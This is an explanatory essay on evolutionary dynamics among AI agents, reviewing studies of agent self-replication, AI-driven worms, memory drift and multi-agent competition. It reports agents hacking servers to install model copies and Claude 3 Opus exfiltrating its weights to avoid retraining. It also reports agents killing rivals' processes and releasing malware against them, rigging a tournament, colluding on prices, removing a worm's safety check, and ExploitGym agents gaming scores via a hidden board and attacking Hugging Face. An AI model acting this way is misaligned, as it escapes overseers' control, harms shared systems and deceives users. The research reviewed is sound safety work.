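Suppose that agents running three different models compete for a cluster and that each copies its weights exactly. Selection can sort the models, and the best of the three may displace the others. After that, every agent has the same weights and further copying will not change them, so there is no cumulative adaptation.

Weights change when somebody trains them. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models as organisms that reproduce when people fine-tune them or train successors from them. Lewontin's conditions can hold in that population, but developers decide which models to keep and copy, so the process resembles dog breeding more than the evolution of programs that replicate without human control.

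Models can also train on material they generate themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that two models' share of safe responses tended to fall over 200 steps of such training. Training can therefore produce heritable differences that nobody intended, though it takes much more computation than copying a file.

### Memory that changes between copies

An agent passes on an exact copy of its memory file, but the file's contents may be quite different by the time the agent copies itself again. Agents with limited space keep merging and summarising their notes, and because each rewrite starts from the last one, mistakes can build up.

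*BioMem* (2026) compared an agent's memories with the records they came from. On one set of medical tasks, about 10% of the memories the agent had never rewritten contained unsupported information, compared with 80% of those it had rewritten at least five times. The memories it rewrote most may have been harder to get right, which would exaggerate the effect of rewriting. In an example from *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), somebody's plan to build an academy became a statement in memory that she was already building it.

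Facts can also disappear. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) traces one line about a favourite skincare brand through a summary with a word limit. As the summary grew, the line moved from 40% to 93% of the way through, and the system removed it when cutting the text to the limit.

Such errors can make an agent less capable. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that an agent could become worse at the problems its memory came from. Performance improved when the researchers stopped the model from overwriting old entries. It improved about four times as much when they also hid the old entries while the model wrote new ones, so that earlier mistakes could not influence later entries.

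These studies follow individual agents, but a lineage in which each copy inherits its parent's notes and goes on rewriting them would probably have the same problem. Suppose a useful note raises an agent's copying rate by a fraction $s$, and rewriting destroys the note in a share $u$ of copies each generation. The note can spread only if

$$(1+s)(1-u) > 1$$

If an agent's memory contains a note that helps it copy itself, and a tenth of copies lose that note, the note must raise the copying rate by more than 11% for selection to spread it faster than it is lost. Heavily rewritten memories may lose too much in copying to keep such improvements. Model weights may have the opposite problem, because they are copied so exactly that there is too little variation for them to adapt.

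Memory can also change an agent's behavior without changing its weights. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work, after which its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "goal drift" for a gradual departure from an agent's original instructions caused by biases in its memory, and proposes periodically checking the memory against a record that cannot change. A lineage could therefore become misaligned through its memory alone, and exact copies would inherit the problem.

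### Tool code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that agents can accumulate improvements outside their weights. The experiment began with one coding agent, whose model stayed fixed. Over 80 rounds, agents produced new versions of themselves by changing their own code. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

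The gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the original code solved 19.0% of the problems and the evolved code solved 59.5%. Two changes along the winning lineage lowered the score, much as a harmful mutation preceded the evolution of EQU in Avida.

However, an outside program bred these agents. Over a run of about two weeks, it chose the parents, tested each new agent and discarded any that could no longer edit code. In an unsupervised lineage, the agents would have to test their copies themselves, or faulty copies would be removed only if they survived less often than others. Copies would also inherit bad code. In Shao and colleagues' tests, agents that made and reused their own tools introduced potential security flaws in over 76% of cases.

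### Hintze's self-copying models

In all of these studies, people or outside programs did whatever copying occurred. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, published in November 2026, Arend Hintze of Dalarna University made language models themselves the replicators.

Each of Hintze's models produces a text that serves as its genome. A sealed test environment runs the text as a program that trains a new, tiny model from scratch, and the new model learns to produce the same text. Any mistakes in its text are mutations. The environment supplies the computing power, as a cell supplies the machinery a virus needs to replicate, but it does not determine what the offspring will be.

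The first ancestor had about 1.2 million weights. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring were exact copies, and none of the altered ones could reproduce. Almost any error broke the program, as in other ordinary code. Hintze then added text with no function. A mutation in that text passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring, and then to all 20 offspring of one of them, which showed that these models can inherit changes.

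To test selection, Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor copier with about 27,000 weights. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Each model received the same computing budget, 40 trillion arithmetic operations. It spent part of this, $C$ trillion, on its own training and one trillion on each offspring, so

$$\text{number of offspring} = \lfloor 40 - C \rfloor$$

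where the brackets mean "round down". The ancestor's training cost 15.6 trillion operations, which left enough for 24 offspring. The environment then drew the next 100 models at random from everyone's offspring. A model could do better by training more cheaply, which gave it more offspring, or by copying itself more accurately, which meant that more of them worked.

Copy fidelity rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations, though only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked at the start. Two mutations, a slightly wider network and faster learning, caused the increase. The ancestor made 2 exact copies among its 24 offspring. A descendant with the wider network made 12 out of 21, and one with both mutations made 21 out of 25. All 88 working models in the last generation had both mutations.

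This is cumulative adaptation, because the second improvement arose in a model that already had the first. But the example is short, and it began with a copier that Hintze had deliberately made poor.

In an earlier run, the environment chose parents by copying speed alone. A damaged mutant that barely trained its model could be copied extremely quickly, and it took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, so the population died out in generation 18. A sterile variant could not normally take over an unsupervised population, because only working copies produce more copies. Tests of replicators should therefore check whether the copies can reproduce, as well as how quickly they are launched.

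### What lineages lose

Hintze also followed single lineages that carried content with no effect on their success. One carried a short story, which lost its title, picked up misspellings and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. Another carried 100 facts. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines containing them had mutated, and the model correctly answered 84 of 100 questions about the facts.

A third lineage was selected only for its score in a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. It learned to play perfectly in 107 steps, and most of its variation was in the part that played the game. An early mutation doubled the resources needed to make each copy, but selection did not act against it because only the game score counted.

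A lineage of agents that rebuilds its models in every generation might lose its safety training as easily as it would lose a short story, if neither affects copying. Copying the weights exactly would preserve both.

The losses were much larger when Hintze tried to copy a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, with 0.6 billion weights. Its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, more than any model could reproduce for its offspring, so the child had to learn from text that its parent generated. Training on two billion tokens took about two days on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor, or three days on a high-end consumer card.

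That child recovered about a third of its parent's margin over chance on seven standard tests. For example, if guessing scores 25% and the parent scores 61%, a child that recovers a third of the 36-point margin scores 37%. The child copied its genome far better than it copied its parent's knowledge. Most of its offspring had working genomes, but the child was most likely to lose the facts its parent was least sure of, and it resembled its parent least on text unlike what the parent normally wrote.

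Hintze measured only one generation of this loss but expects each later one to lose more. If every generation kept a third of the previous one's margin, a great-grandchild would have less than 4% of the original. More training would help, though perhaps not enough. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at about 41% of the parent's margin, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so the limit is uncertain. Training 100 children on ten billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

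### Models that mutate their own weights

Another method, which takes less computation, is to copy the weights and change a few at random. Hintze tried this with models of about 10,800 weights, running 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The models had to copy themselves and play the falling-block game, in which the ancestor scored 50%.

The working models improved to an average of only 57 to 60% and then stalled. Most mutations that had any effect damaged the copying code, and these harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection removed them. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, but 12 survived because they stopped mutating after a change disabled the step that altered the weights.

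A model that stops mutating spreads because more of its copies are sound. In the formula from the Avida experiments, the rate of sound copies is $w\,e^{-m}$, where $w$ is the copying rate and $m$ is the average number of harmful changes in each copy. A model that has stopped mutating has $m=0$, so if all models copy at the same rate, its numbers relative to its rivals' grow each generation by a factor of $e^m$, where $m$ is the rivals' value. If that value is 0.1, a non-mutator that starts as one model in 100 makes up half the population after about 46 generations. By then the population has also lost most of its chances of improving. When Hintze tried to prevent this by giving exact copies a fitness of zero, all 80 further populations died out.

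*Self-Replicating Language Models* concludes that this kind of evolution may limit itself, because selection favours accurate copying and a language model, unlike any organism, can copy itself perfectly. The reasoning is sound for copying errors, which are mostly harmful, but the direct evidence comes from very small models, and populations stopped mutating at only one of the four rates. Hintze did not test models that copy their weights and then train the copy further. The conclusion also does not cover changes to instructions, memory and tool code, which an agent can make without changing its weights.

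### Agents defined by short text files

*Personality Self-Replicators* argues that these other parts are enough for evolution. Its main example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became popular in early 2026. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that text files define how an OpenClaw agent behaves. One file sets out its personality, values and communication style, and the agent reads it at the start of every session.

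To replicate, an agent needs only to copy its text files and start a new instance, because anyone can download the framework and a commercial provider can run the model. Any addition to those files is a mutation that later copies inherit. eggsyntax argues that agents that spread well would become more common and keep varying, so they would get better at spreading over time, up to the limits of the underlying model. Unrelated agents could also exchange text, which would blur their lines of descent, as happens with botnets when operators copy each other's password lists.

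Text is much better than code for passing on instructions, because a language model can usually follow them despite a misspelling or an odd sentence. In Hintze's first test, none of the altered copies could reproduce. Instructions did evolve in the simulated market described earlier, but an outside program managed the reproduction, as in the *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

The post compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and does not predict a catastrophe. In March, eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm during 2026 below 20%.

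Text may also carry less of an agent's character than the argument suggests. *persona self replication experiment*, an April 2026 post, reports that copying a conversation to another model did not reliably reproduce the characters some users had drawn out of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the experiment, a character directed the training of a new copy with another AI model's help. Afterwards, it could hardly tell the copy's answers from its own, identifying its own 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

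That test roughly measures copy fidelity. When the alternative was an untrained GPT-4o with the same instructions, the character mistook the other model's answers for its own 78% of the time, so it could evidently tell the two apart. Still, the experiment suggests that instructions alone may not pass on everything about an agent when the underlying model changes.

### Objections to the argument

One commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* pointed out that an effective agent needs a leading model, which is expensive to run, and doubted that agents could raise much money through scams. This objection is serious because if the average agent runs out of money before it has paid for one successful copy, the reproduction number $R$ is below 1 and the lineage dwindles, however easy its files are to copy.

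The same commenter ran an OpenClaw agent and found it passive, often asking permission before it acted. The commenter thought that even someone who wanted to build a self-perpetuating agent would fail, because the leading models were not inclined to behave that way. But the commenter expected this to change within six to nine months, as open models, which people can retrain, reached the level that leading models had in March.

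Another commenter argued that Claude shows a fairly narrow range of characters whatever its instructions, because training has fixed much of its behaviour. If so, many edits to an agent's files would have little effect, and selection would have less variation to act on than the differences between files suggest. Edits to plans and working methods could still matter, as the gains from rewritten tool code show.

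Another objection was that a growing population would soon use up the available resources. That would limit the number of agents but not prevent selection among them, just as full slots did not prevent it in the slot model.

eggsyntax agreed that many lineages would die out, and that much depends on how an altered agent performs compared with its parent. Edited text probably does better on this than Hintze's mutated code, but the post offers no measurement.

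## How far AI agents have copied themselves in tests

Researchers have tested whether AI agents can copy themselves when told to, whether they do so unasked, and whether their copies can copy themselves in turn. Most of these tests date from 2025 or later. A positive result on the first question does not imply one on the other two. The results are strongest for copying on instruction.

### Copying on instruction

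Early tests examined the necessary abilities one at a time. In April 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, reported how five leading models did on 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups, and in 9 of them when the tasks were at their hardest. A model can meet that standard with only a 7% chance of success per attempt, since

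$$1-(1-0.07)^{10}\approx 0.52$$

The models that Black and colleagues tested could rent cloud machines and write programs that copied themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks. Installing copies on new machines and keeping them running were also among their weakest areas. The tests included a task in which each copy had to copy itself in turn. Occasional success may not be enough for an agent that has to complete many tasks in a row.

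Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, told 32 AI systems, each built on a different model, to create a separate running copy of themselves. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials. The number of successes rose from one in ten trials for a system with 14 billion weights to seven in ten for one with 123 billion.

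The researchers gave each system access to the target, a simulated machine on a server they controlled, but did not explain how to make the copy. A trial succeeded if the copy was running and answered queries. Pan and colleagues argued that such a copy could then copy itself, but success did not require it to do so.

The tests mainly used models whose weights anyone can download. An agent that uses a company's model over the internet can copy everything except the model, so the company can shut down the original and all its copies together.

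In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026), a study from the research group Palisade, agents also had to break into the target. The researchers told each agent which server to attack and asked it to install a working copy of a model there. They had built the server themselves, with one simple weakness and no defences.

| Model (release date) | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
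|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
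| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The best success rate rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart. Most of this improvement was in copying rather than breaking into the server. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse, but only six of those runs ended with a working copy. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 runs and produced 29 working copies.

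The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B. The 81% therefore measures how often a model copied another model, rather than itself. Any later copies would depend on Qwen's abilities, and Qwen succeeded in only 19% of the runs it did not refuse. The rates in the last column exclude refusals, which is reasonable for measuring ability but overstates how often an instruction led to a copy. Counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's rate from 33% to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19% to 7%.

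### Copying that nobody asked for

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a load-balancing task like the one in the risk management framework described earlier. Each agent ran a service on a managed Kubernetes cluster and had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as demand changed. It was not told to copy itself. Each model had ten trials.

Since making some copies was sensible, the researchers needed a measure that would separate reasonable copying from excess. They defined a risk score

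$$\text{risk score} = S\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,O+\tfrac{1}{2}\,A\right)$$

where $S$ is the share of trials in which the agent made at least one copy and $O$ is the share in which it made more copies than the task required. $A$ is the total number of copies across all trials, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that never copies itself scores 0, and one that always makes far too many copies scores close to 1.

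Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in all ten trials. Qwen made more copies than it needed every time, 66 in total, and scored 1.00. Claude made 20, never more than it needed, and scored 0.05. Zhang and colleagues concluded that over half of the 21 models they tested had a strong tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

The score has some odd features. GPT-4o made too many copies in only one trial but scored 0.55, because it made 38 copies in total. If two new copies in a trial count as too many, as Claude's results suggest, about 20 of the 38 must have come from that one trial. The score also barely changes with the number of copies at the top of the range. The published results imply that $A$ is about 0.1 for 20 copies and close to 1 for 27, so it is barely higher for an agent that made 66.

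The score also does not penalise an agent for ignoring a prohibition. In a variant of the test, the researchers forbade agents to consume cluster resources, a rule that deliberately conflicted with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself. Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in all ten trials, but its overuse rate stayed at zero because it made no more than the task needed.

This was also probably not self-replication in the sense used so far, because the orchestrator made the copies, as it does for an autoscaler. The results are better evidence about whether agents limit their use of shared resources than about whether an agent would copy its weights to another machine unasked.

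Pan and colleagues reported cases in which an AI system working on an unrelated task discovered that people intended to shut it down and copied itself to another machine before they did. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and others in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials. The model had first received extra training on documents indicating that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that extra training, the rate was 0.5%.

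In both experiments, researchers gave the agents a reason to escape. Air and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The absence of spontaneous attempts is reassuring about agents in ordinary use, but less so about agents whose goals or circumstances give them a reason to avoid shutdown.

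### Chains of copies

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could copy themselves. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave one instruction to an agent running Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The agent broke into the second machine, installed its own weights and software there, and started a copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no person intervened until the researchers ended the experiment. However, the researchers had set up each machine so that its agent would find the next target without searching for it.

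Since this was a single demonstration, it says little about how reliable such chains are. Air and colleagues have better figures for the larger Qwen3.5-122B, because they saved a successful copy at each stage and restarted from it many times. Excluding refusals, the original agent succeeded in 19% of runs, a copy in 9% and a copy of a copy in 6%. The decline doesn't prove that later copies were worse, because each generation faced a different target. But if each agent had only one attempt, a chain of three successes would occur about once in 1,000 tries:

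$$0.19\times 0.09\times 0.06\approx 0.001$$

A copy could keep trying until someone removes it, so its reproduction number $R$ is the success rate per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts it makes. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts to replace itself on average, and at 33% it needs three. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so three attempts might take only a few hours.

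A copy also needs new machines to attack. The machines in this study had powerful graphics processors, which few servers on the public internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding such machines that are both reachable and vulnerable, but they did not test this.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues studied a population in which any copy could spread to several machines. They reported 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The agent used an unmodified open model that fits on one data-centre graphics processor. It started without knowing what was on the network and had to work out for itself how to get into each machine. The researchers had given every machine at least one weakness, and none had active defences.

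By the end, copies had started on an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines, or 61.8%. The worm gained full control of an average of 23.1 machines, or 70%. Guan and colleagues write that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but that percentage is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm correctly identified.

The longest chains reached seven generations, but only in two of the 15 runs. The average was 5.1.

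Individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded 44% of the time. The worm took over a larger share of machines than that because copies retried machines on which others had failed. It still spread much more slowly than earlier worms. Slammer infected most of its targets within ten minutes, while this worm took about five days to reach half of a small network. Unlike Code Red, which grew exponentially, this worm grew roughly linearly at first, perhaps because the copies took over the easiest machines early and then had to spend their time on harder ones.

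Most of these copies did not include a language model. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have a graphics processor, so on average at least 15 of the 20.4 copies would have had to send prompts to a model running elsewhere. In the main runs, every copy used a pool of processors that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the agent had to copy the model too, and 22 of 32 attempts succeeded. The researchers had written software to help with copying because the agent made too many mistakes without it. With this software, the agent started a copy on 88% of the machines it controlled.

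In one run that Guan and colleagues left out of their results, they had accidentally included a file of the network's passwords with the worm, which spread quickly once it found them. After 80 hours they stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again. A lineage with an $R$ well above 1 can recover from a single survivor, so an incomplete clean-up may delay the spread only briefly.

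In October, Zhou and Freeman examined much cheaper hardware in three tests. In one, with 15 television boxes, they installed the model themselves. In another, a model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of unfamiliar hardware.

The third test covered the whole process on eight simulated household devices. GLM-5.2, a more capable open model, spread a separate model with 8 billion weights to all eight devices in four of five trials and to seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. As in the Palisade tests with Claude, a stronger model was installing a weaker one, so the test shows that GLM-5.2 could manage the copying, but not that the small model could have continued alone. No test had a small model copy itself from one real household device to another.

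Zhou and Freeman's estimate that such a replicator would double in days is therefore a projection rather than a measurement. Even a very large population would have little computing power. Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of cheap television boxes and routers, had more than two million devices at its peak. At 15 devices per copy, it could have run about 133,000 copies of the researchers' model. Together, these would have had about as much computing power as 40 H100s, a common data-centre graphics processor. The copies would be much harder to switch off than 40 H100s, though, because they would be spread across people's homes.

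### How much harm AI-enabled worms could do

Experts told Live Science that they worried less about AI acting on its own than about criminals using AI agents to automate known attacks. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research centre GovAI, estimates the harm from people who use AI to help them build worms that destroy or encrypt data, rather than from agents that copy themselves.

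The models for such worms are WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, and estimate that worse versions of either could have caused around $100 billion. Both worms used leaked attack methods that the US National Security Agency had developed. Halstead and Righetti argue that developing methods this powerful is by far the hardest part of making such a worm.

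They therefore surveyed cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters about what would happen if AI made that part easier. In the scenario, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop such a method alone in three months, using publicly downloadable models without safeguards. Compared with a world in which AI stopped improving, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

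Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, so these figures are rough orders of magnitude. They answered between July 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model showed a large improvement in developing attacks. The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look conservative.

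Their figures do not apply directly to misaligned replicators, because the figures depend on how many people would want to release a destructive worm and on the damage it would do to data. An agent that copied itself to stay in operation might have good reason to leave the data alone.

### Defenders, income and inherited variation

Nobody tried to stop the agents in any of these tests. Reuters noted in *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) that Anthropic had removed some security steps. As in Tierra before its memory filled up, the removal rate $d$ was close to zero. The worm in Guan and colleagues' experiment gained about three machines a day, so defenders who cleaned and repaired more than three a day could probably have held it back.

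The agents also did not need to earn money, because the researchers supplied and paid for the computers. Since the longest of these experiments also lasted only a week, the tests did not show whether a lineage could earn enough to keep running.

Inherited variation was also mostly absent, since copies normally received the same weights and instructions as their parents. One partial exception was the Anthropic study, in which agents could pass notes about solving technical problems to the next generation. 华尔街见闻 reports that this raised the success rate for setting up a model on a new device from 45% to as much as 84%, so information that one generation acquired made the next one better at copying. But the study compared agents with and without notes, and did not test whether lineages with better notes would displace those with worse ones.

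The other exception was unplanned. Guan and colleagues had built a safety check into their worm, and a fault in the check prevented copies from starting on certain machines. Several times, an agent removed the check from a copy, which then ran. The network's isolation did not depend on the check. Selection could act on this kind of change, because copies without the check could run on machines where the others could not. The researchers did not report whether later generations inherited the change or whether it became more common.

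The copies competed little because Guan and colleagues had designed them to cooperate. Each copy reserved its next target, left alone the machines that others already held, and shared useful information with the rest.

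## How AI agents behave when they compete for one system

Agents without such rules can seriously obstruct one another. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), some Claude agents released self-replicating malware against their rivals. In each episode, three instances of one model had orders to move the same Python software to different programming languages, so their tasks were incompatible. The instances ran on separate virtual machines, and the software ran on a fourth. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

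### Force, passivity and truce

All the models soon interpreted the interference as sabotage and retaliated. Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if an agent shut its rivals out of the system, by passivity if all but one refused to carry on, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to end the conflict. Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model when it came out in June 2026, reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. Claude Sonnet 5 had the next highest truce rate. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. Anthropic attributes the older models' escalation to their failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

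In many of the truces, the agents worked out that their orders conflicted and that the others were not hostile. They removed their harmful code, left written apologies and asked a person to step in.

The 98% figure measures how the conflicts ended, not how the agents behaved during them. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent had already won by force before it backed down and agreed to a truce. If it had permanently destroyed a rival's work, the truce would not have undone the damage.

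A truce could also leave users worse off. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament to see which programming language made the software perform best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but Rust would probably win, and called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". The others accepted the result and gave up on what their own users had asked for.

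All three agents in an episode ran the same model, so an agent inclined to offer a truce was dealing with two others inclined to accept one. The experiment did not test groups running different models, where an agent that stands down might lose to one that doesn't, like a miner that infects a machine and leaves a rival running on it.

### An accidental contest

Behaviour that Anthropic had seen in real use inspired the experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published two months earlier, describes the one case Anthropic had found while monitoring internal use. Anthropic had set Mythos 5 agents to work on maths problems, and a fault in the set-up sometimes started several of them in the same workspace, where they had to share files, software tools and a limit on requests to outside services. Many of the agents ended the other agents' processes and tried to protect their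 own. Some wrongly concluded that an automated safeguard was shutting them down.

Each of these agents could have solved its problems without stopping the others, and they competed only because they shared a workspace. This case is therefore a better example of competition for resources than the planned experiment, in which users gave the agents incompatible orders.

It is still a single case, and Anthropic classes such conflicts as very rare in the use it monitored. That rate is hard to apply elsewhere because most of the agents presumably had a workspace to themselves. Conflict could still be common among agents that have to share one.

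### Too many requests for one queue

Agents can also damage a shared system without attacking anyone. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they quickly set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

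A simple model shows why an agent would do this. Suppose there are $n$ agents, agent $i$ sends $x_i$ requests a second, and the system picks at random among the requests it receives. The agent's share of the accepted jobs is then

$$\frac{x_i}{x_1+x_2+\dots+x_n}$$

If ten agents each send one request a second, each gets 10% of the places. An agent that switches to 30 a second gets 30/39, or 77%. If the other nine do the same, each agent is back to 10%, but the system must handle 300 requests a second instead of 10. If one agent then went back to one a second, it would get only 0.4%.

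Economists call this overuse of a common resource. Each agent gets the whole benefit of its extra requests, but handling them takes up bandwidth that all the agents need for their jobs. Copies of the Slammer worm similarly slowed one another down by filling the networks they were spreading through.

Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but adds that whether this works depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. A quota on each agent's requests does not depend on either, because it removes the advantage of sending more requests.

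The agents' similarity probably made the flood worse. Anthropic points out that one agent differs from another only in its model, its context (the text it has to work from) and the software around the model. When these are alike, agents tend to make the same choice even when they have many options. In one test, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave a new branch of their code the same name. In a repeated game where players could cooperate or betray one another, the agents all settled on one strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which sharply reduced everyone's reward.

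Similar agents can also stop competing. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same amount. Each agent tried to maximise its own profit. A seller gains by undercutting the rest, so prices should fall towards cost. Agents that could communicate privately had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without any direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

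### Behaviour that passes between agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. The agents had made the board in a software store that they all used.

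Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and they mostly discussed how to get a passing score anyway. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased OpenAI model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's tests had launched all of them, so the board could spread behaviour among agents but could not create new ones.

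About ten hours after the main board began, the agent that had started it heard from a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. It handed its findings and unfinished projects to the new agent in a file, and the new agent went on to organise the work of hundreds of agents. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received an assignment that traced back to the new agent.

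Agents also copied one another's working habits. On 9 July one agent created a mailbox, a separate place on the board for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent found the board's main listing too crowded and created its own mailbox, apparently without having seen the first. Another mailbox appeared about eight hours after that. Within about seven minutes, a different agent had looked at it, noted in its reasoning that it would follow the new convention, and set up its own, which eventually held 124 entries. METR regards this as the earliest clear case of copying that it found. A count of mailboxes alone would not distinguish copying from independent invention, which seems to be how the second mailbox arose.

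Some habits outlasted the agents that began them. On 13 July, after a case of mistaken identity, agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had written them. That day, at least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures. Later, a new wave of agents discovered the board and took up the practice from the messages there.

The attack spread faster than either convention. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part on the morning of 11 July. After one of them showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share rose within hours to more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some time. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested took about five days to reach half of 33 machines. A message can spread without a new machine, and hundreds of agents can read it at once.

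In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that misbehaviour seems to have spread "memetically" through the group, as ideas spread among people. The main difficulty with this view, which Anderson also raises, is that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 1,200 on the board may have been the ones most willing to join an attack. Training may also have contributed, since OpenAI had trained agents to work with other agents in some settings. A fair test would compare agents with the same tasks and inclination to cheat, and give only some of them access to the board. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found this kind of spread easy to prevent so far.

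This objection applies less to the mailbox case, because the agent wrote in its reasoning that it was following a convention it had just seen. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and warns that these agents made mistakes, so the individual histories are more convincing than the totals.

### Competition without inheritance

None of these cases shows natural selection among agents. Of Lewontin's conditions, heredity is the one most clearly missing.

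In the conflict experiment, the three agents had the same weights but differed in their orders and in what had happened since they started. Those differences could decide which agent won. The Rust agent, for example, had a faster language. But the winner did not start new agents from its own files. The next episode began with three fresh instances, and nothing the last winner had learned carried over. More episodes would have given Anthropic better estimates of each model's behavior without changing that behavior.

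The self-replicating programs that agents released did multiply, but the agents designed them, much as a programmer gives a botnet the ability to remove rivals. Selection among these programs would also require inherited differences between copies, which Anthropic does not report.

Inheritance affects whether a behavior such as flooding a shared queue spreads among agents. Suppose 100 agents share a queue, and 20 of them have notes that tell them to flood it. Each flooder gets enough jobs done to create two new agents, while each of the others can create one. If new agents receive their parent's notes, the next generation contains 40 flooders and 80 others, raising the flooders' share from 20% to 33%. If new agents instead start from a standard set of files that makes one in five of them a flooder, the share is 20% again, however well the flooders did. With inheritance, flooding could keep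 spreading even as it reduced the number of jobs the system completed.

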